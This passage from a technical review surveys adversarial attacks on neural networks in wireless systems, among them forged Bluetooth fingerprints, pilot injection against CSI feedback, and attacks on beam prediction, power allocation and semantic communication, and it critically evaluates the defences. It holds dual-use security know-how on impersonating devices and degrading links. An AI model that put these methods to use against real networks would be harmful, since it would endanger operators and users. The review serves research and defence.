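| Everything | One chosen device, PGD | −25 dB | 71.6% (convolutional) |
| Everything | One chosen device, PGD | −5 dB | 98.9% (convolutional) |
| Not the model or its training data, but had recordings of the same devices | Any wrong label, universal | −30 dB | 88.2% (LSTM) |
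| Not the model, its data or its devices; imperfect timing | Any wrong label, universal | −18 dB | 81.7% (convolutional) |

Noise of the same power had hardly any effect. The success rate of the universal perturbations levelled off at about 90% as they grew stronger, because the classifier eventually gave every packet the same label, which was correct for one device in ten.

Ma and colleagues added the perturbation in software, without transmitting it, to the *spectrogram*, a record of how strong each frequency is over time, which their classifiers take as input. The perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs) in the table therefore compare powers inside the receiver's software, not at either antenna. This setup favours the attacker because the experiment does not establish that any radio signal could produce the altered spectrograms. Overlapping radio waves add together, but their strengths in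 a spectrogram do not simply add. Ma and colleagues present this setup as a worst case.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. PGD misled the convolutional network on 96.2% of packets at −54 dB but only 94.8% at −30 dB, although success should rise with power. The last row gives 81.7%, but the paper's conclusion gives the same figure as 80.5%. These gaps are too small to change the general result.

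The last row is the closest to a practical attack. Each LoRa packet begins with eight identical preambles. The simulated attacker listens to two of them to find the timing, then starts perturbing the signal after a further delay of up to a millisecond. At these settings a preamble lasts about a millisecond, so the perturbation misses two or three of the eight. Extra power made up for most of the loss. An attacker who transmitted continuously without synchronising did worse.

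This attacker had a little more prior knowledge than Ma and colleagues suggest when they describe it as having almost none. It built the same kind of spectrogram as the victim, and five of the ten devices used to train the surrogate model were the same make of board as all ten victim devices.

The targeted attacks also do not demonstrate impersonation by an outsider. Ma and colleagues perturbed packets from devices the classifier was trained to recognise, so their result suggests that a hijacked sensor could pass for a more privileged one. An outsider's radio has its own imperfections, which the attacker would also have to hide.

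### Forging a fingerprint over the air

In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) mimicked a transmitter's fingerprint in experiments with real transmitters. Yuan and Sahay wrote that nobody can do this because another device's defects are too difficult to replicate. Albousayri and Hamdaoui used 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model and two software-defined radios, one for the victim's receiver and one for the attacker. The attacker could record the target device but had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

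Their method estimates eight imperfections of the target, including its frequency error and the imbalance between the two components of its signal. Nobody knows the true values, so they trained the estimating network by reconstruction. Let $x$ be a recorded signal, $b$ the bits decoded from it and $\hat\Theta(x)$ the estimated imperfections. A fixed formula, $\mathrm{Mod}$, generates a Bluetooth signal from bits and imperfections, and training minimises

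$$\|\mathrm{Mod}(b, \hat\Theta(x)) - x\|,$$

plus a similar term for the phase. To forge a message, the attacker puts new bits into the formula and keeps the target's imperfections. A second version of the attack then refines the signal slightly with PGD on a surrogate classifier.

When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed the forged signals directly into a classifier for 12 devices, it gave more than 97% of them the target's label, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. A plain PGD perturbation reached about 63%, and only with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier. It also corrupted 14.63% of the message's bits, which makes it useless for sending a believable false reading. With all 31 devices enrolled, success fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, partly because some boards have very similar flaws.

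They then transmitted the forgeries through a cable, across 1.5 metres of open space, around a large metal obstacle, and from 7 metres away in a room with many reflections. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) fell from about 38 dB on the cable to between 9 and 13 dB at 7 metres, and the success rate also fell. The attacker's transmitter added its own flaws to the signal, chiefly a frequency error of 870 Hz, or about a third of a millionth of the carrier frequency. Measuring these flaws and correcting for them in advance raised the success rate by up to 20% and brought it close to that of direct injection.

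Hardware distortion therefore seriously hinders only attackers who do not calibrate. The effect of fading is harder to isolate because the obstructed and distant links had both more reflections and weaker signals. The classifier also had to match every signal to an enrolled device, with no "unknown" option. A real admission system should have that option, and would probably reject some of the weaker forgeries.

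This attack works mostly by imitating hardware rather than by exploiting errors peculiar to neural networks. In tests with several kinds of classifier input, the version without PGD did slightly better over the cable and the open path, and PGD helped only when the path was obstructed. A conventional classifier that measured the same eight imperfections might be just as easy to deceive.

Researchers have also tested attacks on modulation classifiers with real transmissions. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues sent perturbations between software-defined radios over a physical channel. They computed one perturbation for each type of modulation, which worked on any signal of that type regardless of timing and required little enough computation to use in real time. The perturbations also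 worked when sent from a separate transmitter, although *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) points out that such a transmitter must account for its own channel to the receiver. Attackers can also exploit hardware distortion, which *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) uses as the trigger for a backdoor.

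### Transmitters that hide from classifiers

Sandler and colleagues intended their perturbations for the legitimate side, to protect a link from eavesdroppers and from jammers that first identify a signal's modulation. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal avoids most of the difficulties described so far. The signal and the perturbation leave the same antenna, so the receiver gets

$$y = h(x + d) + n.$$

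Both parts travel the same path $h$, so they stay aligned and the PSR is the same at every receiver as at the transmitter. The transmitter also knows $x$ in advance. However, it usually does not know the eavesdropper's classifier, and it must not corrupt the message for the intended receiver.

In *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a small 4G network of software-defined radios to test whether altering pilot signals could hide a transmitter's radio fingerprint. Five transmitters of two makes sent pilots to a receiver, where a neural network identified the transmitters with 99% accuracy. They used the network's parameters to compute a perturbation and added it to the pilots before transmission. Changing a tenth of the pilot elements could be enough to hide the fingerprint, and random noise was less effective. The receiver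 still decoded every block, and the data rate dropped significantly only when the perturbation budget exceeded four times the largest used to hide the fingerprints. The classifier's parameters were known and it ran on the pilots' intended receiver, so the experiment does not cover an eavesdropper elsewhere with an unknown model.

An eavesdropper can also filter the signal before classifying it. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, tested this on a public dataset with 26 types of modulation. A PGD perturbation at −20 dB fooled the classifier on 97.65% of signals, but only on 44.62% after the eavesdropper applied an ordinary narrowband filter. PGD spreads the perturbation's energy over all the frequencies that the receiver samples, and the filter removes everything outside the signal's own band. When Wen and colleagues confined the perturbation to that band and to the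 moments that most influenced the classifier, it fooled the classifier on 90.17% of signals even after filtering.

The transmitter in this test knew the eavesdropper's model, and the simulation did not show how fading would affect the perturbation. Wen and colleagues also did not measure bit errors at the intended receiver, which the perturbation could cause because if it passes through the eavesdropper's filter, it also passes through the receiver's. If the perturbation acts like noise, a PSR of −20 dB would lower the SNR of their test signals from 18 dB to about 16 dB.

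Yuan and Sahay studied an eavesdropper that tries to distinguish five trusted devices from the rest of a set of 30 Wi-Fi transmitters. They used recorded signals and added the perturbations in software. The eavesdropper was right about 88% of the time without a perturbation, but an unprepared eavesdropper's accuracy fell to as little as 30% under FGSM and 20% under PGD. A transmitter that wants to hide should aim for 50%, because there are only two possible answers and an eavesdropper who noticed the pattern under PGD could reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time.

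Yuan and Sahay designed an eavesdropper that splits the signal into short windows and examines the strength of each frequency in each window. Its classifier relied on the middle frequencies, while the perturbations mainly altered the highest or lowest ones. Against PGD, its accuracy settled at about 60% when its network had the same architecture as the intended receiver's classifier, and at about 80% when the architecture was different. Yuan and Sahay then tested an adaptive attack, in which the transmitter computed its perturbation against this design. The eavesdropper's accuracy again fell to low levels as the perturbation grew stronger.

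Self-perturbation still counts as an adversarial attack because the definition does not depend on whether the perturbation is legitimate. The name also makes practical sense because the same perturbed signal reaches every receiver in range. A transmitter that hides its modulation from a spy also hides it from the regulator, and a pump sensor that erases its fingerprint may lose access to a factory network that admits devices by fingerprint. Yuan and Sahay's intended receiver avoids this problem with a second neural network trained to remove such perturbations before identification.

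### Defending these classifiers

The choice of input can make a classifier harder to deceive. Albousayri and Hamdaoui compared five kinds of input and found impersonation least successful against classifiers that use the *phase derivative*, the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next. This input also gave the best accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, so the protection does not appear to reduce accuracy. However, the attacker's surrogate always used raw samples. The study did not test an attacker who expects the phase derivative and trains a surrogate on it.

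*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) jointly addresses two problems in modulation recognition. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, often fails against attacks absent from the training data. Classifiers also lose accuracy when the channel or hardware differs from those in the training data.

Their first step is *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt quickly. Each training task combines one attack method with one surrogate model. From its current parameters $\theta$, the classifier takes a trial step on some of the attacked signals, with $L_{\text{support}}$ as its loss on them:

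$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{support}}(\theta).$$

Training then adjusts $\theta$ so that $\theta'$ does well on other signals from the same task. Repeating this over many tasks produces a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new attack with a few examples.

The second step, *domain adaptation*, happens after deployment. An additional network is trained to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal came from the old environment or the new one. The classifier is trained to make this prediction fail while still identifying the modulation correctly, which favours features that are useful in both environments. This step needs many unlabelled signals from the new environment but only a few labelled ones, which the receiver can get from pilots.

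Owfi and colleagues trained their model on one public dataset and tested it on another with harder channels, using the seven modulation types that both contain. The table shows the share of attacked signals that each version of the model misclassified. Versions that adapted used ten labelled examples per modulation type.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Ordinary further training | Domain adaptation |
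|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Clean signals | 0.796 | 0.638 | 0.561 |
| Adversarial training | 0.660 | 0.580 | 0.520 |
| Meta-learning on attacks | 0.536 | 0.452 | 0.391 |

The error rate falls from 0.857 to 0.391, but 0.857 is six sevenths, the rate expected from random guessing among seven types. Adversarial training with the same domain adaptation is a fairer comparison, and meta-learning clearly improves on its error rate of 0.520. Meta-learning also needed only 5 labelled examples per type and about half a second of adaptation to reach an accuracy for which adversarial training needed 15 examples and 1.7 seconds. The best version still misclassifies nearly four signals in ten. The table has no error rates for unattacked signals, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes the attack causes.

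Owfi and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attack. They paired 5 attack methods with 11 surrogate networks, trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other 5. Each method belongs to 11 pairs, so all 5 methods must have appeared in training. The "unseen" attacks were new combinations of familiar methods and networks, recomputed for the new dataset. None of them targeted the defended classifier or a copy trained in the same way, although an attacker who knew the design could build such a copy from the same two public datasets. The adaptation step also learns from signals received while the attacker is transmitting, so a patient attacker might be able to poison it.

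## Attacks on channel measurement, beamforming and power allocation

A base station can also use learned models to measure channels, aim beams and divide power among its users. When these models err, the base station sends energy in the wrong direction or in the wrong amounts, which lowers users' data rates.

### Why a base station needs to know the channel

A *massive MIMO* (multiple-input, multiple-output) base station has dozens or hundreds of antennas that transmit together. In *beamforming*, every antenna sends the same symbol, with its phase chosen so that all the waves arrive at the device in step. With 32 antennas, the device receives 32 times the power it would receive from a single antenna transmitting with the same total power, a gain of 15 dB. If the phases are random, the device receives, on average, only as much power as it would from the single antenna.

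Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the list of channels from each antenna to the device. The best beam has the same direction as $\mathbf{h}$. If the base station aims with an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ instead, the device receives only a fraction of the best possible power:

$$\frac{|\mathbf{h}^{H}\hat{\mathbf{h}}|^2}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2\,\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}.$$

This fraction, called the *alignment*, is 1 for a perfect estimate. With 32 antennas, a random guess has an average alignment of 1/32, or about 0.03. Alignment depends only on the estimate's direction, so doubling a perfect estimate would still give a perfect beam.

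### From pilot to reconstructed channel

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated a link on which the device has to report the downlink channel. Their base station has 32 antennas and their device one, and the process has five steps:

1. The base station sends pilots on 1,024 narrow frequencies. Each antenna has 32 of them to itself.
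2. The device estimates the channel from the received pilots with a conventional statistical formula. The estimate has 864 complex numbers, one for each antenna and each of 27 path delays.
3. A neural network on the device, the encoder, compresses the estimate into 104 numbers.
4. The device rounds each number to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and sends the resulting 208 bits. Error checks and retransmissions make sure that they arrive correctly.
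5. A second neural network at the base station, the decoder, reconstructs the channel from the bits.

The report has about one bit for every eight real numbers in the estimate. Such a short report works because channels at one site resemble each other, and the two networks learn the common patterns in training.

The attack comes before any of this compression. The attacker transmits during the pilots, so the device's basic estimate changes from $h + n/p$ to

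$$\hat h = h + \frac{gd + n}{p}.$$

The device then compresses and reports a corrupted channel estimate. All 208 bits of the report can pass the error check and still describe the wrong channel, because the check only detects errors introduced during transmission.

### What pilot injection does to the beam

Zhai and colleagues measured the damage with the *normalised mean-square error* (NMSE), which is the energy of the error divided by the energy of the true channel:

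$$\mathrm{NMSE} = 10\log_{10}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mathbf{H}-\hat{\mathbf{H}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{H}\|^2}\right]\ \text{dB}.$$

At −10 dB, the error has a tenth of the channel's energy. At 0 dB, it has as much energy as the channel, and a base station would get the same error by ignoring the report and assuming a channel of zero.

The simulated attacker has 32 antennas and transmits with 40% of the energy that the base station puts into its pilots, a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −4 dB at the transmitter. A neural network trained on many simulated channels generates the attack signal to increase the error in the final reconstruction. The table compares this signal with simpler interference of the same transmitted energy when the attacker has a strong direct path to the device.

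| Interference | Error in the device's estimate | Error at the base station | Alignment | Data rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 dB | −10.83 dB (8%) | 0.921 | 3.290 |
| Copy of the real pilots | −21.52 dB | −10.79 dB (8%) | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Gaussian noise, not aimed | −16.30 dB | −10.31 dB (9%) | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Gaussian noise, aimed at the device | −2.73 dB | −4.45 dB (36%) | 0.728 | 2.988 |
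| Designed to corrupt the device's estimate | 5.63 dB | −1.82 dB (66%) | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Generated to corrupt the reconstruction | 2.80 dB | 0.84 dB (121%) | 0.485 | 2.429 |

The generated signal makes the error in the base station's channel estimate larger than the channel itself, while unaimed Gaussian noise has little effect. Aiming accounts for about half of that gap in decibels, since noise sent in a beam towards the device raises the error to −4.45 dB. The generated signal delivers almost exactly the same energy to the device as this beamed noise, so the remaining 5.3 dB comes from the waveform design.

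The signal in the fifth row does more damage to the device's estimate than the generated one, but much of the damage disappears in compression and reconstruction, so the design has to take the neural networks into account. A fixed waveform designed against the whole chain reached 0.62 dB at the base station, almost as much as the generated signal. The attack therefore exploits the learned models as well as the open pilot channel. Zhai and colleagues did not run the same attack on a conventional feedback scheme, so the experiment does not show whether learned compression makes pilot injection worse.

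At an error of 121%, the beam still delivers roughly half the power it should, and the data rate falls by only 26%. That loss would probably not affect a pump sensor that sends a few bytes an hour, unless the sensor was already at the edge of coverage, but it might affect a camera streaming video. When the attacker's transmitted energy equalled that of the pilots, the rate fell to 1.684 bit/s/Hz, about half its normal value.

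### What the attacker needs

The attacker knows both neural networks, the pilots, the device's estimation formula, the rounding rule and the statistics of its own channel to the device. It does not know the noise, the current state of its own channel, or the current channel between the base station and the device. Many white-box attackers in wireless studies know more, but this is still a lot to assume, since the encoder and decoder may be proprietary. The attacker must also synchronise its signal with the pilots in time and frequency.

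These statistics include the direction and phase of the direct path to the device, which stay fixed throughout the simulation. A beam from 32 antennas is only about 3 degrees wide, so an attacker would have to know where the device is and follow it if it moved. Zhai and colleagues tested an attacker with wrong information about the direct path's strength, but not its direction. The attack remained disruptive, with an error of 2.04 dB instead of 2.83 dB at a PSR of −2 dB.

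The direct path matters because the attacker can predict that part of the channel. Without a direct path, the attack at −4 dB achieved an error of only −8.59 dB on ten test channels. An attacker who knew the exact state of its own channel achieved 1.27 dB on the same channels, and the data rate fell from 3.223 to 2.320 bit/s/Hz. The pump sensor might therefore be safer behind a row of machines than in view of a car park, at least from attackers who cannot measure the path to it.

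The PSR of −4 dB also makes the attack look subtler than it is. In the simulation, the attacker and the base station have equally good average paths to the device, but the attacker can aim its signal at the device, while the base station sends its pilots unaimed. The simulation's settings imply that aiming adds 14.6 dB, so the interference arrives with more than ten times the power of the pilots. A device could plausibly notice such a jump in received power. Zhai and colleagues tested retraining as a defence but did not test detection.

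### Retraining the feedback networks

Their defence is a form of adversarial training that alternates between training the attack generator and the feedback networks, updating the generator twice for each update of the encoder and decoder. The encoder and decoder learn equally from clean and attacked pilots, while the estimation formula stays the same.

Zhai and colleagues then tested the defence with an adaptive attack, meaning a new attack trained against the finished system. Across six combinations of channel type and attack power, the defended system's error was 2.40 to 3.79 dB lower than the undefended system's. In the case shown in the table, the error fell from 0.84 to −2.31 dB. It would have fallen to −3.55 dB against the old attack, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated the benefit by 1.24 dB.

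An error of −2.31 dB is still 59% of the channel's energy. The data rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586 bit/s/Hz, recovering less than a fifth of the loss from the attack. The defence helped more against the stronger attack at 0 dB, where the rate rose from 1.684 to 2.251 bit/s/Hz. But when there was no attack, the defence increased the error from −12.28 to −10.29 dB in a comparison with equal training time. Each defended system was also trained on the same type of channel and attack power on which it was later tested, which an operator could not know in advance.

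A network can have a lower error and still produce a worse beam. In one test at 0 dB, networks trained only on attacked pilots had a lower error than networks also trained on clean pilots (−0.72 against 1.31 dB), but they also had a lower data rate (1.871 against 2.266 bit/s/Hz). A decoder can reduce its squared error by shrinking its output towards zero when the input is doubtful, but this does not improve the output's direction. Studies of attacks on CSI should therefore report the data rate as well as the error.

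The results also vary between training runs. At 0 dB with a strong direct path, one run of the attack produced an error of 7.06 dB, but the average over three runs was 4.64 dB.

### Attacking the report on its way back

An attacker could instead interfere with the device's report. *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback* (2020) describes a white-box attack that was destructive to learned feedback in simulation. The system it attacked used *analogue* feedback, in which the device transmits the compressed numbers directly as signal values, so any interference shifts the numbers the decoder receives.

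Digital feedback removes most of this opportunity, because a small perturbation usually leaves the bits unchanged and the error check catches a larger one. Zhai and colleagues report that an earlier study by Zhu, Cui and colleagues, published in August 2026, found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions it considered. The later study, which shares several researchers with the earlier one, attacks the pilots instead. This corrupts the channel measurement itself, so error checks cannot help. The two results are compatible because they concern attacks on different parts of the system.

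Learned transmission of CSI may even be harder to attack than conventional transmission. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) compares a learned system for sending CSI with a classical one that compresses the data and adds error correction in separate steps. The attacker consistently needed much more power against the learned system to cause the same reconstruction error. Concentrating the perturbation on a vulnerable part of the classical system cut the power needed to attack it by up to half.

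### Predicting the best beam

At millimetre-wave frequencies, signals weaken so quickly that a base station must use narrow beams even to make first contact with a device. The conventional method is to try every beam and keep the strongest. A learned model can save time by predicting the best beam from measurements of only some of them.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked a simulated model that uses the received strengths of 12 beams to choose one of 24. The attacker knew the model and the exact strengths, and used a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. At PSRs between −40 and −20 dB, measured at the receiver, the attack reduced accuracy far more than noise did. At higher PSRs, noise was about as effective.

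A wrong beam may do little harm, because the neighbour of the best beam is often nearly as strong. Kim and colleagues therefore designed an attack that tries to make the model choose the worst beam, then the second worst, and so on through the $k$ worst. Forcing one of the 4 worst was harder than forcing one of the 12 worst. Strong noise could at most make the model choose the better and worse groups about equally often, whereas the targeted attack could make it favour the worse group.

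In this experiment, Kim and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the list of received strengths, which ignores how hard some changes would be to produce physically. The best perturbation will generally raise some strengths and lower others. An attacker can easily raise one by transmitting while the base station tests that beam, but lowering one would require cancelling part of the pilot, which requires knowing its phase and timing the transmission precisely. An attack restricted to raising strengths would be a more realistic test.

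Later work on beam prediction has concentrated on defences. Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation*, reported that adversarial training and *defensive distillation*, which trains a second model on the softened outputs of a first, each protected beamforming prediction models. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, argue that adversarial training needs examples of every possible attack and often overfits to them, and that distillation fails against large perturbations.

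Their own defence puts a *variational autoencoder* in front of the beam classifier. This neural network compresses its input into a probability distribution and rebuilds the input from that. They train it to turn attacked signal strengths back into clean ones, then adjust the classifier to work on the rebuilt values. In simulation the combination kept 85% accuracy at different perturbation sizes, 15 to 20% better than distillation on average, and lost no accuracy on clean inputs. The attackers in these tests had partial or no knowledge of the model. As with any defence that cleans the input, a white-box attacker could compute a perturbation through the autoencoder and the classifier together.

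*Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) instead checks whether a prediction is reliable. For each layer of the classifier, the method finds the training examples whose internal values are closest to those of the new input, and looks at which beams were right for them. If those beams don't match the prediction, the input is probably unusual, for instance because a jammer has raised one of the strengths. A base station could respond by trying every beam. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, this would mean measuring 24 beams instead of 12, which is a modest overhead if done occasionally but a large one if an attacker could trigger it constantly.

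### Dividing the power

A base station also decides how much of its transmit power each user gets. More power for one user means less for the others and more interference in neighbouring cells. One common rule maximises the product of all users' signal quality, subject to a limit on each cell's total:

$$\max \prod_{j,k}\gamma_{jk} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k}\rho_{jk}\le P_{\max}.$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the power for user $k$ in cell $j$, and $\gamma_{jk}$ is the ratio of that user's signal to interference plus noise. Solving this problem takes time, and the solution changes whenever the users move. A neural network can learn to compute the powers directly from the users' positions.

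A power allocation model outputs a set of numbers and no class label, so the attacker needs a measure of success other than misclassification. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) replaced the loss in FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) with $\sum_k\hat\rho_{jk}$, the total power that the model assigns in one cell. They counted an attack as successful when this total exceeded $P_{\max}$, the most the base station can transmit, which makes the allocation *infeasible*.

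The simulated attacker knows the model and the true positions of all 20 users in four cells, and shifts their reported positions, for example by spoofing satellite navigation signals. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) repeats the attack and adds adversarial training. The table gives the share of power allocations that became infeasible for a small model with about 7,000 parameters and a large one with about 202,000. The last column covers projected gradient descent (PGD) and a similar iterative attack.

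| Model | Beamforming method | Shift per user | Random shift | PGD | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Suppresses interference | 28 cm | under 5% | 58% | up to 13% |
| Large | Suppresses interference | 28 cm | 18% | 91% | 20–25% |
| Small | Maximises signal only | 42 cm | under 2% | 48% | under 1.5% |
| Large | Maximises signal only | 42 cm | 15% | 96% | 12–18% |

The larger model is more accurate on clean inputs and easier to attack. (The introductions of the two papers give maximum success rates of 86% and 85%, lower than the highest figures in their own results.)

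Manoj and colleagues chose small shifts because satellite positioning is typically wrong by a couple of metres, so nobody would notice a change of 28 centimetres. But random shifts of that size made 18% of the large model's allocations infeasible in one setting, and ordinary positioning errors are several times larger, so the model would probably fail regularly even without an attacker. After adversarial training, random shifts of the tested sizes caused no infeasible allocations, which may be the more useful result for an operator.

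The base station can also easily correct an infeasible total by scaling all the powers down to the limit. Manoj and colleagues consider this fix but point out that the corrected powers may still be badly divided. To measure the resulting loss, they changed the attacker's goal to reducing the users' combined data rate, with shifts of up to 71 centimetres. The median combined rate fell from above 50 to below 45 bit/s/Hz. This loss of about 10% is a better guide to the danger than the 91% rate of infeasible outputs. Rescaling recovered part of the loss, and adversarial training with rescaling reduced it to about 1 bit/s/Hz.

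Attackers without access to the model did worse. When Manoj and colleagues computed shifts on the large model and applied them to the small one, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, little better than random shifts. Shifts computed on the small model and applied to the large one succeeded 20 to 30% of the time at 42 centimetres with one beamforming method and about 45% with the other. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works without knowing each input. Its universal perturbations made as many as 60% of allocations infeasible when the attacker knew the model and as many as 40% when the attacker did not.

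### Reflecting surfaces and satellite links

A *reconfigurable intelligent surface* is a panel of many small elements, each of which reflects radio waves with an adjustable phase. If the reflection from element $i$ reaches the device with strength $a_i$ and the controller adds a phase $\theta_i$, the received signal is

$$y = \left(h + \sum_i a_i e^{j\theta_i}\right)x + n.$$

The controller, which can use a learned model, sets the phases so that the reflections arrive in step with the direct signal, much as a base station does with its antennas.

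Bui and colleagues suggest that such models could be attacked, but they did not test this. They cite an autoencoder that replaces a link with a controlled surface and a deep-learning design for surfaces in IoT networks, and note that neither study considered an attacker. The pilot-injection results make their concern more plausible, since errors in channel estimates would affect a controller that relies on them. The results do not show how much harm would follow. Zhai and colleagues' comparison showed that a larger error in the estimate can lead to a smaller error at the base station, and a model that sets phases might likewise reduce the effect of some errors and amplify others.

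Bui and colleagues also tested no attack on satellite links, but they cite a neural network that obtains downlink CSI and designs beams with the help of a low-Earth-orbit satellite. Distance would favour an attacker on the ground who targeted the downlink pilots. A transmitter 600 metres from the device has a 60 dB advantage over a satellite 600 kilometres away, if power falls with the square of distance and the device's antenna receives equally well from both directions. However, an ordinary jammer would have the same advantage, and an attacker with that much power to spare might have little reason to design a perturbation.

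## Attacks on semantic communication

*Semantic communication* sends only the information in users' data that the receiver needs, just as the networks that compress a channel report keep only what the base station needs to rebuild the channel. A camera watching the factory's pump for oil leaks, for example, might send a few numbers about the leak instead of every pixel. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, describe three main parts of such a system: an encoder, a decoder and a shared knowledge base, which holds facts that both sides know and need not transmit. They warn that the receiver can get the wrong meaning even when every packet arrives intact, because the meaning also depends on the models, their training data and the shared knowledge.

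3GPP's first technical report on 6G includes two use cases for semantic communication, according to *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*.

### From two codes to one

*Deep joint source-channel coding*, a common design for images, uses one neural network both to compress the image (source coding) and to protect it against noise (channel coding). Conventional links do these one after the other. The table shows what happens to a picture of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 colour values) sent over a link that allows 768 symbols.

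| Step | Conventional link | Deep joint source-channel coding |
|---|---|---|
| Compress | A program turns the picture into a short string of bits | The encoder network computes 768 symbols directly from the colour values |
| Protect | An error-correcting code adds redundant bits | The same network does this, in a way it learned in training |
| Transmit | Groups of bits select symbols from a small fixed set | Symbols can take any value within the power limit |
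| Receive | A decoder repairs the bits, and a program rebuilds the picture | The decoder network computes a picture from the noisy symbols |
| If noise increases | The picture stays perfect up to a threshold, then collapses | The picture gets gradually worse |

("Perfect" here means free of transmission errors, since compression has already removed some detail.)

With $f$ as the encoder and $g$ as the decoder, the rebuilt picture is

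$$\hat{x} = g(h f(x) + n),$$

and training adjusts both networks to reduce the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ over many pictures. *SecDiff* (2025) describes how this works: training treats the whole chain, including the channel, as one differentiable function. The gradient of the picture's error can therefore reach the encoder through a simulated channel, and the encoder learns to compress and protect at the same time.

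An attacker can use the same property by following the gradient in the other direction to make the picture worse. The joint design also sends no bits that the receiver can check for errors. A conventional receiver can usually tell that decoding has failed and ask for the data again, but a learned decoder produces a picture from whatever arrives.

### The case for greater vulnerability

Bui and colleagues call semantic communication one of the systems most vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They reason that it transmits only the important data, so an attacker wastes no effort on redundant data. In their example, a camera photographs a car, a model reads the licence plate, and the system sends only the plate number to a cloud server. An attack during that transmission targets the number directly.

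They report no experiment for this, and the reasoning is weak. Ordinary compression also removes redundancy, and a few wrong bits can ruin a compressed file, which is why conventional links add an error-correcting code afterwards. A plate number is only a few characters long, so the camera could send it with a strong code and a checksum with almost no overhead. The argument is stronger for joint source-channel coding, which has no checksum and gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

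### The case for greater robustness

The 2026 paper *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* argues the opposite. Its theory starts from the smoothness of the learned decoder. Suppose that a change in the received signal never changes the output by more than $G$ times as much:

$$\|g(r)-g(r')\| \le G\,\|r-r'\|.$$

Let $D^*$ be the picture error that the attacker wants to cause, $N$ the number of symbols and $\sigma^2$ the noise power per symbol. The attacker then needs a perturbation energy of at least

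$$\rho \ge \left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G} - \sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2.$$

A smoother decoder has a smaller $G$ and is harder to attack. The researchers argue that training on noisy channels forces $G$ to be small, because a decoder that was too sensitive to noise would produce poor images.

For the conventional link, they calculate how much Gaussian noise would stop the channel from carrying enough information to keep the error below $D^*$. This is an upper limit on the power an attacker needs, because a cleverer attack would need no more. They conclude that semantic communication is more robust wherever the lower limit on the power needed to attack it is at least as high as the conventional link's upper limit.

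This comparison does not work because the upper limit comes from Shannon's theory, which applies to every system that uses the channel, including the semantic one. Noise strong enough to guarantee that the conventional link fails would guarantee that the semantic link fails too. The semantic system's lower limit could therefore reach the upper limit only if the system performed exactly as well as the theory allows.

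The assumptions also favour the semantic system. The derivation treats the decoder as linear for small perturbations and ignores the compression error that exists even without noise. Noisy training mainly limits the decoder's average sensitivity, because noise spreads its energy over all directions. An attacker uses the most sensitive direction, which could be hundreds of times as sensitive as the average when there are 768 symbols. The theory plausibly explains why noisy training helps, but the claim of superiority depends on the experiments.

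### The experiment and its fairness

The main experiment used 10,000 small test pictures of objects and animals. The conventional link combined BPG, an efficient image compressor, with LDPC, an error-correcting code also used in 5G. Both links had the same number of symbols, transmit power and channel. The attacker knew each system completely, saw the received signal including its noise, and added a perturbation directly to it.

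The researchers measured picture quality by the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the error. They looked for the least power that would reduce the PSNR to 15 dB, at which a typical colour value is wrong by about 18% of its full range.

Against the conventional link, the attacker pushed symbols towards the point where their bits become ambiguous, and pushed ten times as hard on symbols whose bits are in weak parts of the code's structure. Against the semantic link, the attacker took small steps along the gradient of the picture's error. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 12 dB, the attacker needed a power of 0.0075 for the conventional link and 0.11 for the semantic one, about 14 times as much. If these are averages per symbol, as their size suggests, they correspond to perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs) of about −21 and −10 dB at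 the receiver. When the two systems sent channel state information (CSI) instead of pictures, the attacker needed powers of 0.031 and 0.5 at an SNR of 10 dB.

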